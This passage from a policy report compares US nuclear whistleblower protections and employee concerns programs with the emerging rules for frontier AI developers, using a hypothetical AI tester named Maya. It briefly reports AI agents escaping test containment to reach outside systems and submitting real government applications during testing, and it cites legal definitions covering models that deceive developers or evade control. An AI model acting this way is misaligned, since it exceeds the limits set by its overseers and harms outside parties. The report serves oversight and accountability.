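By 1997 the NRC had appointed a senior official to oversee allegations, set deadlines for updating workers on their cases and started investigating more retaliation claims itself. GAO thought these changes should help, but it did not audit how well the agencies had carried them out.

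The NRC rejected its own review team's recommendation to survey plant workers, although a survey would have made its national figures much easier to interpret. A research centre hired by the NRC had proposed mailing the survey to workers at a sample of plants. NRC staff advised against it in November 1994 because of the cost, and because they expected other changes to provide the information. GAO still recommended a survey or some other systematic method, citing the 1996 Millstone review, which had found that NRC inspectors tended to understate how afraid workers were.

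At the time of GAO's audit, the maximum fine was $100,000 a day for each violation. The review team wanted to raise it to $500,000, but the NRC declined. Workers and some others who spoke to GAO agreed that $100,000 didn't deter companies, but disagreed about whether $500,000 would. Some thought companies feared only a shutdown, and others thought bad publicity worked better than a fine.

### Do plants where people speak up run better?

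An NRC literature survey from the early 2000s found a "widespread belief" that safety culture contributes to safe operation, but it found more evidence for this in the chemical industry than in nuclear power. Researchers have since tested the idea with data from US nuclear plants.

The best of these studies is *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014). It analysed 2,876 responses to a survey by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that monitors plants' performance. The responses came from 63 sites, 97% of the plants then operating. The institute invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site in the summer of 2010, and 48% replied.

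The survey had 60 questions on nine aspects of safety culture. Six of the questions measured willingness to raise concerns, for instance by asking whether people were afraid to report their own mistakes to a supervisor. The researchers averaged each site's answers and compared the averages with the site's record in 2010 and 2011. A negative correlation means that sites where people were more willing to raise concerns had fewer problems. A dagger marks statistically significant results.

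| Problem at the site | Correlation, same year | Correlation, next year |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.29† | −0.31† |
| Allegations to the NRC | −0.16 | −0.38† |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.31† | −0.24 |
| Human error rate | −0.37† | −0.16 |
| Impurities in plant systems | −0.22 | −0.36† |
| Lost power production | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Workplace accidents | −0.04 | −0.21 |

Willingness to speak did not correlate significantly in either year with four other measures, which covered inspection findings and recurring problems. Of the 22 correlations, 6 were significant, and about one would be expected by chance. The effects are moderate; willingness to speak accounts for about 10% of the variation between sites in unplanned shutdowns (a correlation of −0.31).

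Sites where people were more willing to speak up internally had fewer allegations the next year, so a high allegation count is, on average, more likely to indicate problems than trust. But willingness to speak up accounts for only about 14% of the variation in allegations, too little to tell what a high count means at any particular plant.

The evidence that speaking up itself made the difference is weaker. Sites that scored well on willingness to speak also tended to score well on management commitment, decision-making and most of the other aspects. When the researchers put all nine aspects into the same analysis, willingness to speak no longer significantly predicted any measure. A "questioning attitude", meaning that staff promptly notice and report conditions that could affect safety, predicted several of the measures better. Good managers may make staff more willing to speak up and also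 make the plant more reliable.

Morrow and colleagues warned that a single survey can't establish cause. The survey may also have missed the most frightened workers, because about half of those invited didn't reply and the institute had asked each site's senior managers to encourage participation.

*An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture* (Joe and Blackwood, 2006) used allegations to measure the work environment at 64 sites from 2001 to 2004. After controlling for each site's previous record, Joe and Blackwood found that allegations in one year helped predict human performance problems the next year. In most of their tests, human performance problems also helped predict later allegations. This suggests that each may contribute to the other, but they called the work preliminary and reported no effect sizes. They also assumed that allegations measure the work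 environment, which is itself in doubt.

Both studies concern workers' behaviour or attitudes, and neither tests whether having an employee concerns program changes them.

### What each side takes from the record

In *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance*, NEI, the industry's policy organisation, describes 20 years of steady improvement in the industry's results. It credits this partly to companies' safety culture, and also to a strong independent regulator, the industry's own institute and a greater focus on the most serious risks. The improvement is measurable, but it has so many causes that nobody can say how much of it came from workers speaking up, let alone from employee concerns programs.

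Some in the industry have also complained that the protections go too far, which led Congress to request a second GAO report, *Nuclear Power Safety* (1997), on whether workers abused the system and whether Labor Department rulings made it harder for companies to manage their staff. A large share of retaliation claims fail the NRC's first test, but this doesn't necessarily mean that workers are abusing the system. A worker can honestly believe that her boss punished her and still lack the evidence to show it, especially when the employer has most of it.

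The NRC concluded from its 2024 figures that workers are, overall, willing to raise safety concerns and that its allegation program is an effective way to monitor their working environment. The claim about monitoring has some support, since the rise in allegations at St. Lucie did point to a real problem. The claim about willingness is mostly an inference, because allegations come only from workers who spoke up, and the NRC interviewed workers at length at only a few sites.

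Workers who had used the system were less satisfied. Those who spoke to GAO generally welcomed the reforms of the 1990s, but some objected that the NRC's policy statement gave duties to companies but not to the agency. They also described costs that don't appear in a count of allegations, such as paying legal fees for years without a salary.

Critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists doubt that culture is the right place to start. In *Nuclear Safety Culture*, Lochbaum (2013) recommended a report by Paul Blanch, a whistleblower who he said had been driven out of the industry. Blanch argued that a safety culture is impossible without regulatory compliance. On this view, workers at a company with posters, surveys and a well-staffed concerns program would still learn from the broken rules that its regulator tolerates. Davis-Besse fits the argument fairly well, because its employees reported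 the acid and the plant kept running.

There is little evidence on how well employee concerns programs work. Comparing plants with and without one would be difficult because most power plant sites already had a program by the early 1990s. Researchers could instead survey workers before and after a plant changes its program, for example by moving it out of the plant manager's control, and compare the results with those from similar plants that made no change.

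## What must frontier AI developers already provide?

Since January 1, 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to give some of their employees an anonymous way to report safety concerns inside the company. US nuclear law has no such general requirement, and the NRC only expects licensees to offer workers a channel for raising concerns. In most other respects, the rules for AI developers are weaker than the nuclear ones, and nearly all of the US rules for AI developers are state law.

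AI rules also have to deal with a problem that nuclear workers seldom face. Unlike Dana, the weld inspector who found a doubtful inspection record, AI employees often can't point to a rule that somebody might have broken. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but the risks these employees feared weren't yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts the letter and the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who put nearly $2 million of equity at risk that year by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

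### Whom California protects, and for saying what

California enacted its law, SB 53, in September 2025, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology laws, lists it as in force from January 2026. The law applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in the legal archive AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Some duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

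The law's new protections apply to "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include loss of control over a model, resulting in death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

Suppose Maya works for a large developer in California, testing whether new models can break into computer systems. She finds a gap in her sealed test environment that she thinks a model could use to reach the internet. In 2026, an OpenAI model similarly escaped from a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Maya is almost certainly a covered employee because assessing this kind of risk is her job, but a network engineer who notices the same gap while replacing a cable may not be. The definition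 also mentions only employees, so it appears to leave out people who work for outside contractors, whom nuclear law protects.

SB 53 protects Maya if she has reasonable cause to believe either of two things. The first is that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

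- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Sayidali and colleagues think this threshold is too high. A model that got through Maya's gap and damaged another company's servers might do serious harm that falls well short of a billion dollars. The words "single incident" also exclude harms that build up one person at a time, such as those caused by chatbots that encourage their users' delusions.

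But Maya has a second option, which their criticism leaves out. She can report a violation of the law's transparency rules without having to show that anybody might die. Those rules require a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. If the company promised in its framework to run dangerous tests in isolation, the gap may be a violation. The rules also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee could also report her company if she knew it was misinforming the public, as FirstEnergy's employees misinformed the NRC about Davis-Besse. The weakness of this option is that each company writes its own framework, and vaguer promises leave Maya with less to report.

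The network engineer still has some protection. SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place, including for employees who are not "covered" but want to report violations of the transparency rules. He does not, however, have SB 53's protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule.

Maya can take her concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. SB 53 doesn't protect her if she tells a journalist, but it does protect internal reports. Nuclear workers could not be sure of that protection until Congress amended their law in 1992. By contrast, the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty* that the Dodd-Frank Act, which covers financial whistleblowers, does not protect people from retaliation if they have reported only to their employer.

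### If the company retaliates

If Maya's employer fires her, the rules on proof closely resemble those in nuclear cases, including the heavier burden on the company. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her lawyers' fees.

Maya can also ask a court for a temporary order while her case is pending. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and it must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when weighing a temporary order. An appeal by the company does not suspend the order. This could help Maya a lot, given how long nuclear workers once waited for the Labor Department to act.

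A developer also may not make any rule or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. It must tell these employees about their rights, either by keeping a notice posted in the workplace or by writing to them once a year.

### The internal channel

Only large developers must have the anonymous channel. It has to accept reports from covered employees who believe in good faith that there is a danger or violation of the kinds described above. The company must send the person who made the report monthly updates on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response.

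At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. The NRC lets nuclear companies decide whether their boards hear about workers' concerns. The California rule makes it harder for executives to keep bad news from directors, but it may also expose Maya, because SB 53 does not require companies to remove details that could identify her.

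SB 53 also doesn't specify who should run the channel, so a company could give the job to the head of Maya's own department. It doesn't require an outside investigator, a deadline for finishing the investigation, an appeal process or publication of the company's procedure. The channel also has to cover only a narrow range of concerns. Some nuclear programs once discouraged workers by accepting only concerns that were "safety-related" in a technical sense, and a channel that met only SB 53's minimum requirements would have the same fault.

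The law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, also don't apply to the channel. They cover false statements and failures to publish documents, report incidents or follow the framework. Employees would have to enforce the whistleblowing provisions largely through their own lawsuits, and a worker who wants to stay anonymous is unlikely to sue over a missed monthly update.

### Reporting to the state

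Maya can report to the attorney general's whistleblower hotline instead of to the company. The attorney general may pass her report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or a state agency, and the report is exempt from public records requests.

SB 53 doesn't specify what happens to Maya's report after that. It has no equivalent of the NRC's 30-day letter, review board or six-month target, and it doesn't require the attorney general to investigate. The attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking the transparency rules, but has no on-site staff like the two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. An on-site inspector could have checked her test environment the same afternoon.

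From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. Like the NRC's allegation figures, it will not include concerns that employees raised only with their companies.

A separate state body, the Office of Emergency Services, takes reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This system mostly deals with harm that has already happened, whereas an employee like Maya may know about the danger beforehand.

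### Illinois, New York and the European Union

Illinois has adopted much of the California model. Its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Large developers will need an internal process for anonymous reports, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for officers and directors. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, presents this as an improvement on California's law, but California's SB 53 already requires all of it. Illinois employees may also call the state attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline.

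SB 315 also amends the state's general whistleblower law to forbid retaliation for disclosing violations in good faith. It creates civil penalties but no private right of action (McDonald Hopkins, *Big tech, meet big oversight*), so employees can't sue under SB 315 itself.

The larger difference is that Illinois will require independent annual audits of large developers' compliance from 2028. An auditor might check that a company has a reporting channel and sends the updates. That would be useful, but interviewing the people who are supposed to use the channel would be much more useful. The NRC used interviews at Palisades to find two departments where employees were afraid to raise concerns.

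New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. AI employees there have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Sayidali and colleagues single out that general law as an exception among state laws, most of which protect only reports of legal violations.

The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people than SB 53. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns (OpenAI (2026)) describes how the company applies the directive in member states where it has at least 50 employees. The directive also protects former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders, among others. It covers reports of possible breaches of applicable EU law, which would include the AI Act where it applies. An employee can request a meeting to discuss a concern, and the company needs her explicit consent to reveal her identity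 to anyone other than authorised staff, unless the law requires disclosure.

EU law can also protect an employee who goes to the press if she has already reported the matter and seen no appropriate action within the legal time limit. Otherwise, it can protect her only if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, that the authorities would expose her to retaliation, or that somebody might destroy the evidence.

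### No federal law yet

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not finished by December 1. Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Either proposal will have to be reintroduced if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January.

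The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses that could let others steal AI technology, violations of federal law on AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths, so it would protect Maya's network engineer. The bill would also void agreements that force employees to take future disputes to private arbitration.

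Congress could also weaken the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of its co-author Lori Trahan (cited in Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026) reports that by the end of November, Trahan was reworking the bill to override only state laws less strict than the federal law. Whether either version would affect the employee provisions depends on the final wording.

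At the White House in September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor or a board committee might give Maya someone else to tell, but the accord does not legally protect her if her employer then fires her.

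### What the companies have published

OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, and it issued a much longer version on January 12, 2026. Anyone who works for the company, including interns and contractors, can report concerns to a manager or to the compliance team, which also runs an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line. OpenAI says it can't use the line's metadata to identify people, which addresses a fear that kept some workers at the St. Lucie nuclear plant from complaining online. The policy also says staff may go to outside authorities at any time without telling the company first.

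OpenAI handles misconduct and "AI safety concerns" differently. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, then investigates and normally gives an update within 30 days. It may check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing some kinds of case. A safety concern gets a review, which the policy expressly says is not a formal investigation. Compliance staff and subject experts check whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. They can then leave the decision where it is, or take the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

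If Maya worked at OpenAI and the head of testing already knew about the gap and had accepted the risk, the reviewers could close her case without deciding whether he was right. She might do better to describe the gap as an intentional violation of company safety policy, which OpenAI would treat as misconduct. A reasonable argument for this approach is that many AI safety disputes are about judgment, and compliance officers aren't qualified to overrule the engineers. But employee concerns programs at nuclear plants do investigate technical disputes.

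The board doesn't necessarily see these reports. Under the policy, concerns go to the Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate", and the audit committee may hear about serious misconduct. SB 53 is stricter, since directors must receive covered employees' reports every quarter.

*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), found other gaps. AIWI is an advocacy group led partly by Karl Koch, who co-wrote the article on federal law. It called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive published by any frontier developer, and judged that the company had at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But the policy did not commit OpenAI to SB 53's monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or annual notice of rights. It also offered no appeal and gave no figures on how many people use the system. AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI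 may do some of these things without writing them down, but an employee deciding whether to speak up can't rely on unwritten practices.

Less is public about the other companies. In a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, xAI reported a non-public policy that applied only to its employees. Anthropic also reported a non-public policy in the institute's November survey, but has since published one on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks. As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs, according to AIWI, so outsiders couldn't tell who received reports or how independent the recipients were.

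AIWI advises employees to see a lawyer before they raise a serious concern internally. It cites research that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure alone is not a strong reason to avoid company channels, because most people probably tell their employer first, so internal reporters would make up most of the cases even if going outside were just as risky.

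### Compared with the nuclear regime

The table shows what the law requires, what companies or regulators may choose to do, and what is absent.

| | US nuclear plants | Frontier AI developers in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from retaliation | Required nationally, including for contractors' workers | Required in California, mainly for safety staff, and in Illinois from 2027; no federal AI law |
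| Internal channel | Voluntary, though the NRC expects one | Required of large developers in California, and in Illinois from 2027 |
| Independence of the channel | Voluntary, unless the NRC orders it at a particular site | Voluntary |
| Regulator intake | Required; NRC staff follow a set procedure | Partly required; California's attorney general takes reports, but SB 53 sets no procedure for investigating them |
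| Inspection of the work environment | Voluntary; the NRC chooses when to do it | Absent |
| Public warning letter | Voluntary; the NRC can send one without finding a violation | Absent |
| Power to stop work | Required; a plant must obey an NRC order to shut down | Absent |
| Procedure for staff dissent | Voluntary at plants; required within the NRC | Voluntary |

California and Illinois law goes further than nuclear law on the internal channel, the monthly updates and the reports to directors. These requirements may change less than they seem to, because most nuclear plants had an employee concerns program by 1993 without being required to, and Millstone's improved only after the NRC had used its power to keep the reactors shut.

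No US agency has that power over AI developers. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a framework for companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that taking part is voluntary and that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. If Maya told a federal agency about the gap in her test environment, the agency could ask the company to fix it before the next test, but if the company refused, the agency would have no licence to suspend.

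## Could a comparable regime be required of frontier AI developers?

An AI company could easily copy an employee concerns program, but the regulator's powers behind it would be harder to reproduce. When managers ignore Dana, the weld inspector, she can go to an agency that has written limits for her plant, inspectors who can look at the pipe, and the authority to keep the reactor shut down.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to discuss AI. Many concern the atomic bomb, arms control or international agencies. A newer group deals with domestic safety rules and treats regulators such as the NRC as possible models. Several works in this group call for a single outside regulator, and Wasil and colleagues would require developers to show that certain risks stay below a set level, as nuclear operators do. Employee concerns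 programs aren't among the lessons Hatz describes, so the case for copying them has to rest on how they have worked at nuclear plants.

Critics of the analogy object that AI software is harder to inspect than uranium and changes very quickly, and that people disagree about its risks. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) replies that some of this criticism is about nuclear weapons, and calls civilian nuclear energy the "most direct parallel" to frontier AI. The differences make it harder to write a technical standard for a model, but they don't remove the need for employee reports, because a regulator depends more on people inside the company when outside inspectors can see less.

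### What the nuclear regime rests on

Unlike nuclear plants, AI developers don't need a licence, but the federal government has still held back a release. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the government put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, and worked with the company to strengthen security before they became available again. But export controls restrict who can obtain a technology, so they may not stop a company from running an unsafe test on its own computers.

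Two House bills would give the government more direct powers. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Under a licence, the company bears the burden of proof instead. Millstone's owner, for example, had to satisfy the NRC before restarting the plant.

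The American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026, would come closer to a licensing system. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model for 30 days before release, and the agency could extend this by another 30. They would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

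Written standards for frontier AI are also weak. At Davis-Besse, any leak from the reactor vessel broke the rules, and an engineer can find out whether something is leaking. The basic test in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which an engineer can't measure.

The safety case is a more promising tool. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The nuclear and aviation industries already use safety cases. A developer writing one would have to make specific claims, such as that test agents cannot reach the internet, and an employee who knew a claim was false would have something definite to report.

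Congress could also write such a rule directly. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) draws on the NRC as a model of accident prevention and argues that frontier AI will need safeguards such as "air-gapping", the physical separation of computers from outside networks. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment language to the bill after OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face.

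AI developers have no counterpart to the NRC's resident inspectors, but outside evaluation is beginning to develop. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" with access to unredacted records at any time. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. OpenAI backs the bill, and Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar ideas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

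These evaluators would be more like Little Harbor, the monitor at Millstone, than like resident inspectors, because the company would hire them. Much of Little Harbor's value came from interviewing hundreds of workers, and the bill's summary does not mention interviews.

No federal agency has an allegation program for AI like the NRC's. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) proposes an office that would accept anonymous reports through a lawyer or an online platform, and advise people who aren't sure they have grounds to report. It would also pay whistleblowers a share of any penalty, which nuclear law does not provide for. This reward would be little use to an employee reporting conduct that breaks no law, because there would be no penalty.

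The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, but none of its nine sections protects employees who report. The bill grew out of a June 2026 discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which did include a section against retaliation.

The people who receive a report must also understand it. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, who co-wrote the American AI Security Act, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. But a regulator's experts are useful only if they see the evidence. At Davis-Besse, NRC inspectors saw warning signs that the agency's specialists never heard about.

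### Legal routes to a regime

| Route | Who could impose it | Legal authority needed | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory duty | Congress or a state legislature | A new law; Congress could override a state's | Fines, complaints and lawsuits by employees |
| Condition for release | A federal regulator | A new licensing or approval law | Refusing or withdrawing approval |
| Condition of government contracts | Agencies that buy AI | Existing purchasing powers, within limits | Withholding payment or ending the contract |
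| Order after a failure | A regulator or a court | Power to stop work, or a lawsuit over a violation | Fines; work stays stopped until the company complies |
| Voluntary code with outside audit | The companies themselves | None | Publicity, and pressure from directors or customers |

Only a statute can give every employee an enforceable right. The Senate's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let a worker complain to the Labor Department and go to court after 180 days without a final decision, according to the legislation tracker Congress Docket. Nuclear workers have to wait a year. But the bill would not require any company to have an internal channel for raising concerns.

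The NRC decided in 1998 that it did not need a binding rule on work environments because it already had enough tools to deal with bad licensees. An AI agency without licences or inspectors would lack those tools, so the case for a binding rule is stronger for AI developers than it was for nuclear plants. Inspectors can't make workers trust a program, but lawmakers could require things an outsider can check, such as whom the investigator reports to and how long cases take.

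Whistleblower bills also seem easier to pass than most AI regulation. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research group LawAI, says such bills have been less controversial than one might expect, even among industry figures who usually oppose regulation. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026. Lau and colleagues report that a business leaders' group has since called for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. President Trump's AI task force is considering mandatory incident reporting and should submit its recommendations around the start of February 2027.

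**A condition for release or for contracts.** If Congress required approval for new models, the regulator could make a working employee concerns program a condition of approval. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that an approval system would be constitutional. The threat of a delayed release would probably worry a developer more than a fine, just as the threat of a closed reactor worried Millstone's operator more than a fine did.

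Agencies that buy AI could act sooner by writing the condition into their contracts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that public-sector whistleblower protections may in some cases cover employees of private companies that sell AI to the government. But a developer could avoid the condition by giving up government business, and an agency that depended on its models might be reluctant to cancel the contract.

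One option is an order after a failure, which is how the NRC made Millstone rebuild its employee concerns program. That order lasted over two years. A FRONTIER Act order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary could perhaps make an outside monitor one of them. But a final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding of imminent risk, and it would have to end once the risk had passed. If a developer fixed the technical fault in a week, the order would end even if employees were still afraid to report problems.

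The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might prevent them from using export controls for this purpose, which they appear to have done in June. A separate power to appoint a monitor, whose appointment would last until the company had shown improvement, would be closer to what worked at Millstone.

The White House accord is an example of a voluntary code with outside audit. It is a single page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the six companies that signed it have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

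A voluntary code is the quickest route because it needs no new law, and an auditor could interview employees if the company agreed. But the company can refuse, or withdraw from the code. The nuclear industry has its own voluntary monitor, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but the plants it monitors also answer to the NRC. Secrecy weakens voluntary rules further, because employees can't report breaches of rules they aren't allowed to read. In August, Fortune reported that the White House would not publish its voluntary framework for reviewing models.

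### Maya's report under two regimes

The hypothetical case of Maya, the AI tester in California, shows what these powers would change. Her employer runs test agents on computers that are supposed to have no internet connection. The computers can reach one internal server, which supplies software. On Monday she discovers that the server passes some requests on to outside websites, so an agent might be able to get out of the test environment. A long test of a new model is scheduled to start on Thursday.

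Real tests have failed in a similar way. Between May and August 2026, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

**Under current law.** Maya tells the head of testing. He replies that no agent has tried to use the server and that replacing it would delay the test by a week. No rule requires him to delay the test, so she writes to the company's anonymous channel. The company must give her monthly updates, but the first could arrive after the test has finished.

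She also calls the state attorney general's hotline, but nobody there has to act before the test begins on Thursday. Her report does little to prevent an agent from escaping, though it may help establish blame if one does.

The head of testing might of course have listened on Monday, as many managers would. Current law works tolerably well when he does.

Under a nuclear-style regime, Maya would enter the fault in a system like a plant's corrective action program. Someone outside the testing team would have to decide whether the isolation still works, and the test would wait until they had an answer. They could probably find out within an hour by trying to reach an outside website from one of the test computers. They would also look for other test environments that use the same server.

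If the head of testing overrules them, Maya can go to the employee concerns program. The investigator asks for the logs of every test environment so the request doesn't identify her. She can also call the regulator at any time. Under the NRC's procedure, an ordinary allegation might wait 30 days for a review board, which is far too long here. An AI regulator would have to treat an open route to the internet as an "overriding safety issue" and respond at once. It could send a resident inspector to the server on Tuesday. If the company refused to close the connection, the regulator could order it to postpone the test.

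This could still fail if the inspector accepted the head of testing's assurance without trying the connection, as the inspectors at Davis-Besse relied on the company's plan to clean the reactor head. But the company would have to overrule several people, including one it does not employ.

If the company dismisses Maya two months later and says it is cutting costs, she may find it very hard to prove retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive at OpenAI who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. A review before dismissal, like those at nuclear plants, would require someone other than the employee's manager to examine the reasons while the evidence was fresh, though it wouldn't necessarily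 settle who was right.

### When employees disagree about a release

Maya's report about the server concerns a testable fault, but many disputes at AI companies are about judgment. Suppose the company closes the connection but finds that the server deleted its logs during part of the test, so nobody can tell whether an agent used the connection. Maya wants to repeat the test before the model's release in three weeks, but her manager thinks the other results are good enough.

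An employee's objection to a model release would correspond to a non-concurrence at the NRC if raised before the release, and to a differing professional opinion if raised afterward. AI developers need a procedure for objecting before release more, because a release can be hard to undo. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded.

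A developer could adapt the NRC's three-person panel, with one member from Maya's list and no member who reports to the head of the release. The NRC gives the final decision to the responsible director, but because a release brings in revenue, the developer should give it to a board committee and require written reasons. The developer could also send the dissent to its outside evaluator.

The NRC's old target of 135 business days would be too long for an AI release, since the model might have a successor by then. Its current target of 11 to 21 business days fits better. The upper end also matches the 30 calendar days that the voluntary federal framework and the NSA bill allow for government review, so the company could resolve a dispute during that review.

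Times like these would suit different kinds of dispute:

- **The same day** for a possible immediate danger, such as an open internet connection, with work stopped until somebody has checked.
- **Ten business days** for an objection to a planned release, with the release on hold.
- **Twenty business days** for an objection to a model already in use, with the panel able to recommend temporary limits on access.

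Ten days is realistic for a simple case, judging by the NRC's trials of its faster process. Repeating a long test could take longer, so the panel should be able to extend the hold. Otherwise the hold should expire, so that one employee can't block a release indefinitely. The ten days should start only when the objector has seen the final test results. If they started earlier, a company could circulate the results on Friday and release the model on Monday.

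An agency that evaluates models would also need a procedure for its own staff to raise objections. Under the American AI Security Act, a dispute within the NSA could use up the review period, and the developer could then release the model without approval. Evaluators should therefore be able to attach objections to the agency's draft recommendations, and a serious objection should be grounds for the 30-day extension. Because much of the material would be secret, an inspector general or a congressional committee with clearance could read objections that can't be made public.

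Staff may not use such a procedure even if it exists. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, surveys found that only 15 percent of NRC staff would be willing to raise a safety concern as a differing professional opinion, and 53 percent said their colleagues wouldn't use the non-concurrence process. Fear may not be the only reason, since some may have found the procedures slow or pointless. An AI agency should ask its evaluators the same questions from the start.

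### Objections and replies

Developers can take reports of AI safety concerns without agreement on what counts as one, although the lack of agreement is the most common objection to such a regime. The NRC accepts claims of "inadequacy" that describe no violation, and decides afterwards whether they matter. The objection is stronger when somebody has to resolve a concern, because that requires a standard. A company's own framework or safety case can supply one until regulators write theirs.

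AI companies also employ people like Maya to find problems, so an employer might argue that the law doesn't protect their reports because they were only doing their jobs. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends that lawmakers explicitly protect what employees say as part of their normal duties. This would be an important addition because the people most likely to notice a danger would otherwise be the easiest to exclude from the law's protection.

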